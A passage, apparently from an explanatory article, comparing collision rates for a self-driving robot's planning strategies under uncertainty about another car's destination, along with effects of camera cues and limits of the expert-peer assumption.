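| The whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The single most probable destination | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| The destination that best fitted the movements, ignoring prior probabilities | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| A destination drawn from the prior, ignoring the movements | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Most of the improvement came from combining the prior with the observed movements, which the robot with a single best guess also did. The percentages in the first column fit a group of 129 encounters, in which case 0.78% is one collision. The second column is better evidence that using the whole distribution helps. When the other car went straight, the robot with a single best guess was the most efficient, because the robot that allowed for both possibilities was sometimes needlessly cautious.

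Adding camera images reduced the remaining risk in a version where the other car's colour showed whether it would turn, much as an indicator light does. The collision rate fell from 1.57% to 0.0% when the other car turned left and arrived first.

However, only the robot is uncertain in this method. Its only unknown is the other car's destination, and the simulated driver chose its actions by solving the game with both cars' true goals. The robot therefore makes the expert-peer assumption, which was true in every test. The results show that a robot should account for its uncertainty about people, but they don't show what happens when people are wrong about the robot. A designer could add the driver's guess about the robot to the unknowns. The networks would then need to train on encounters with drivers who guessed wrong, which Jain and colleagues' data don't include.
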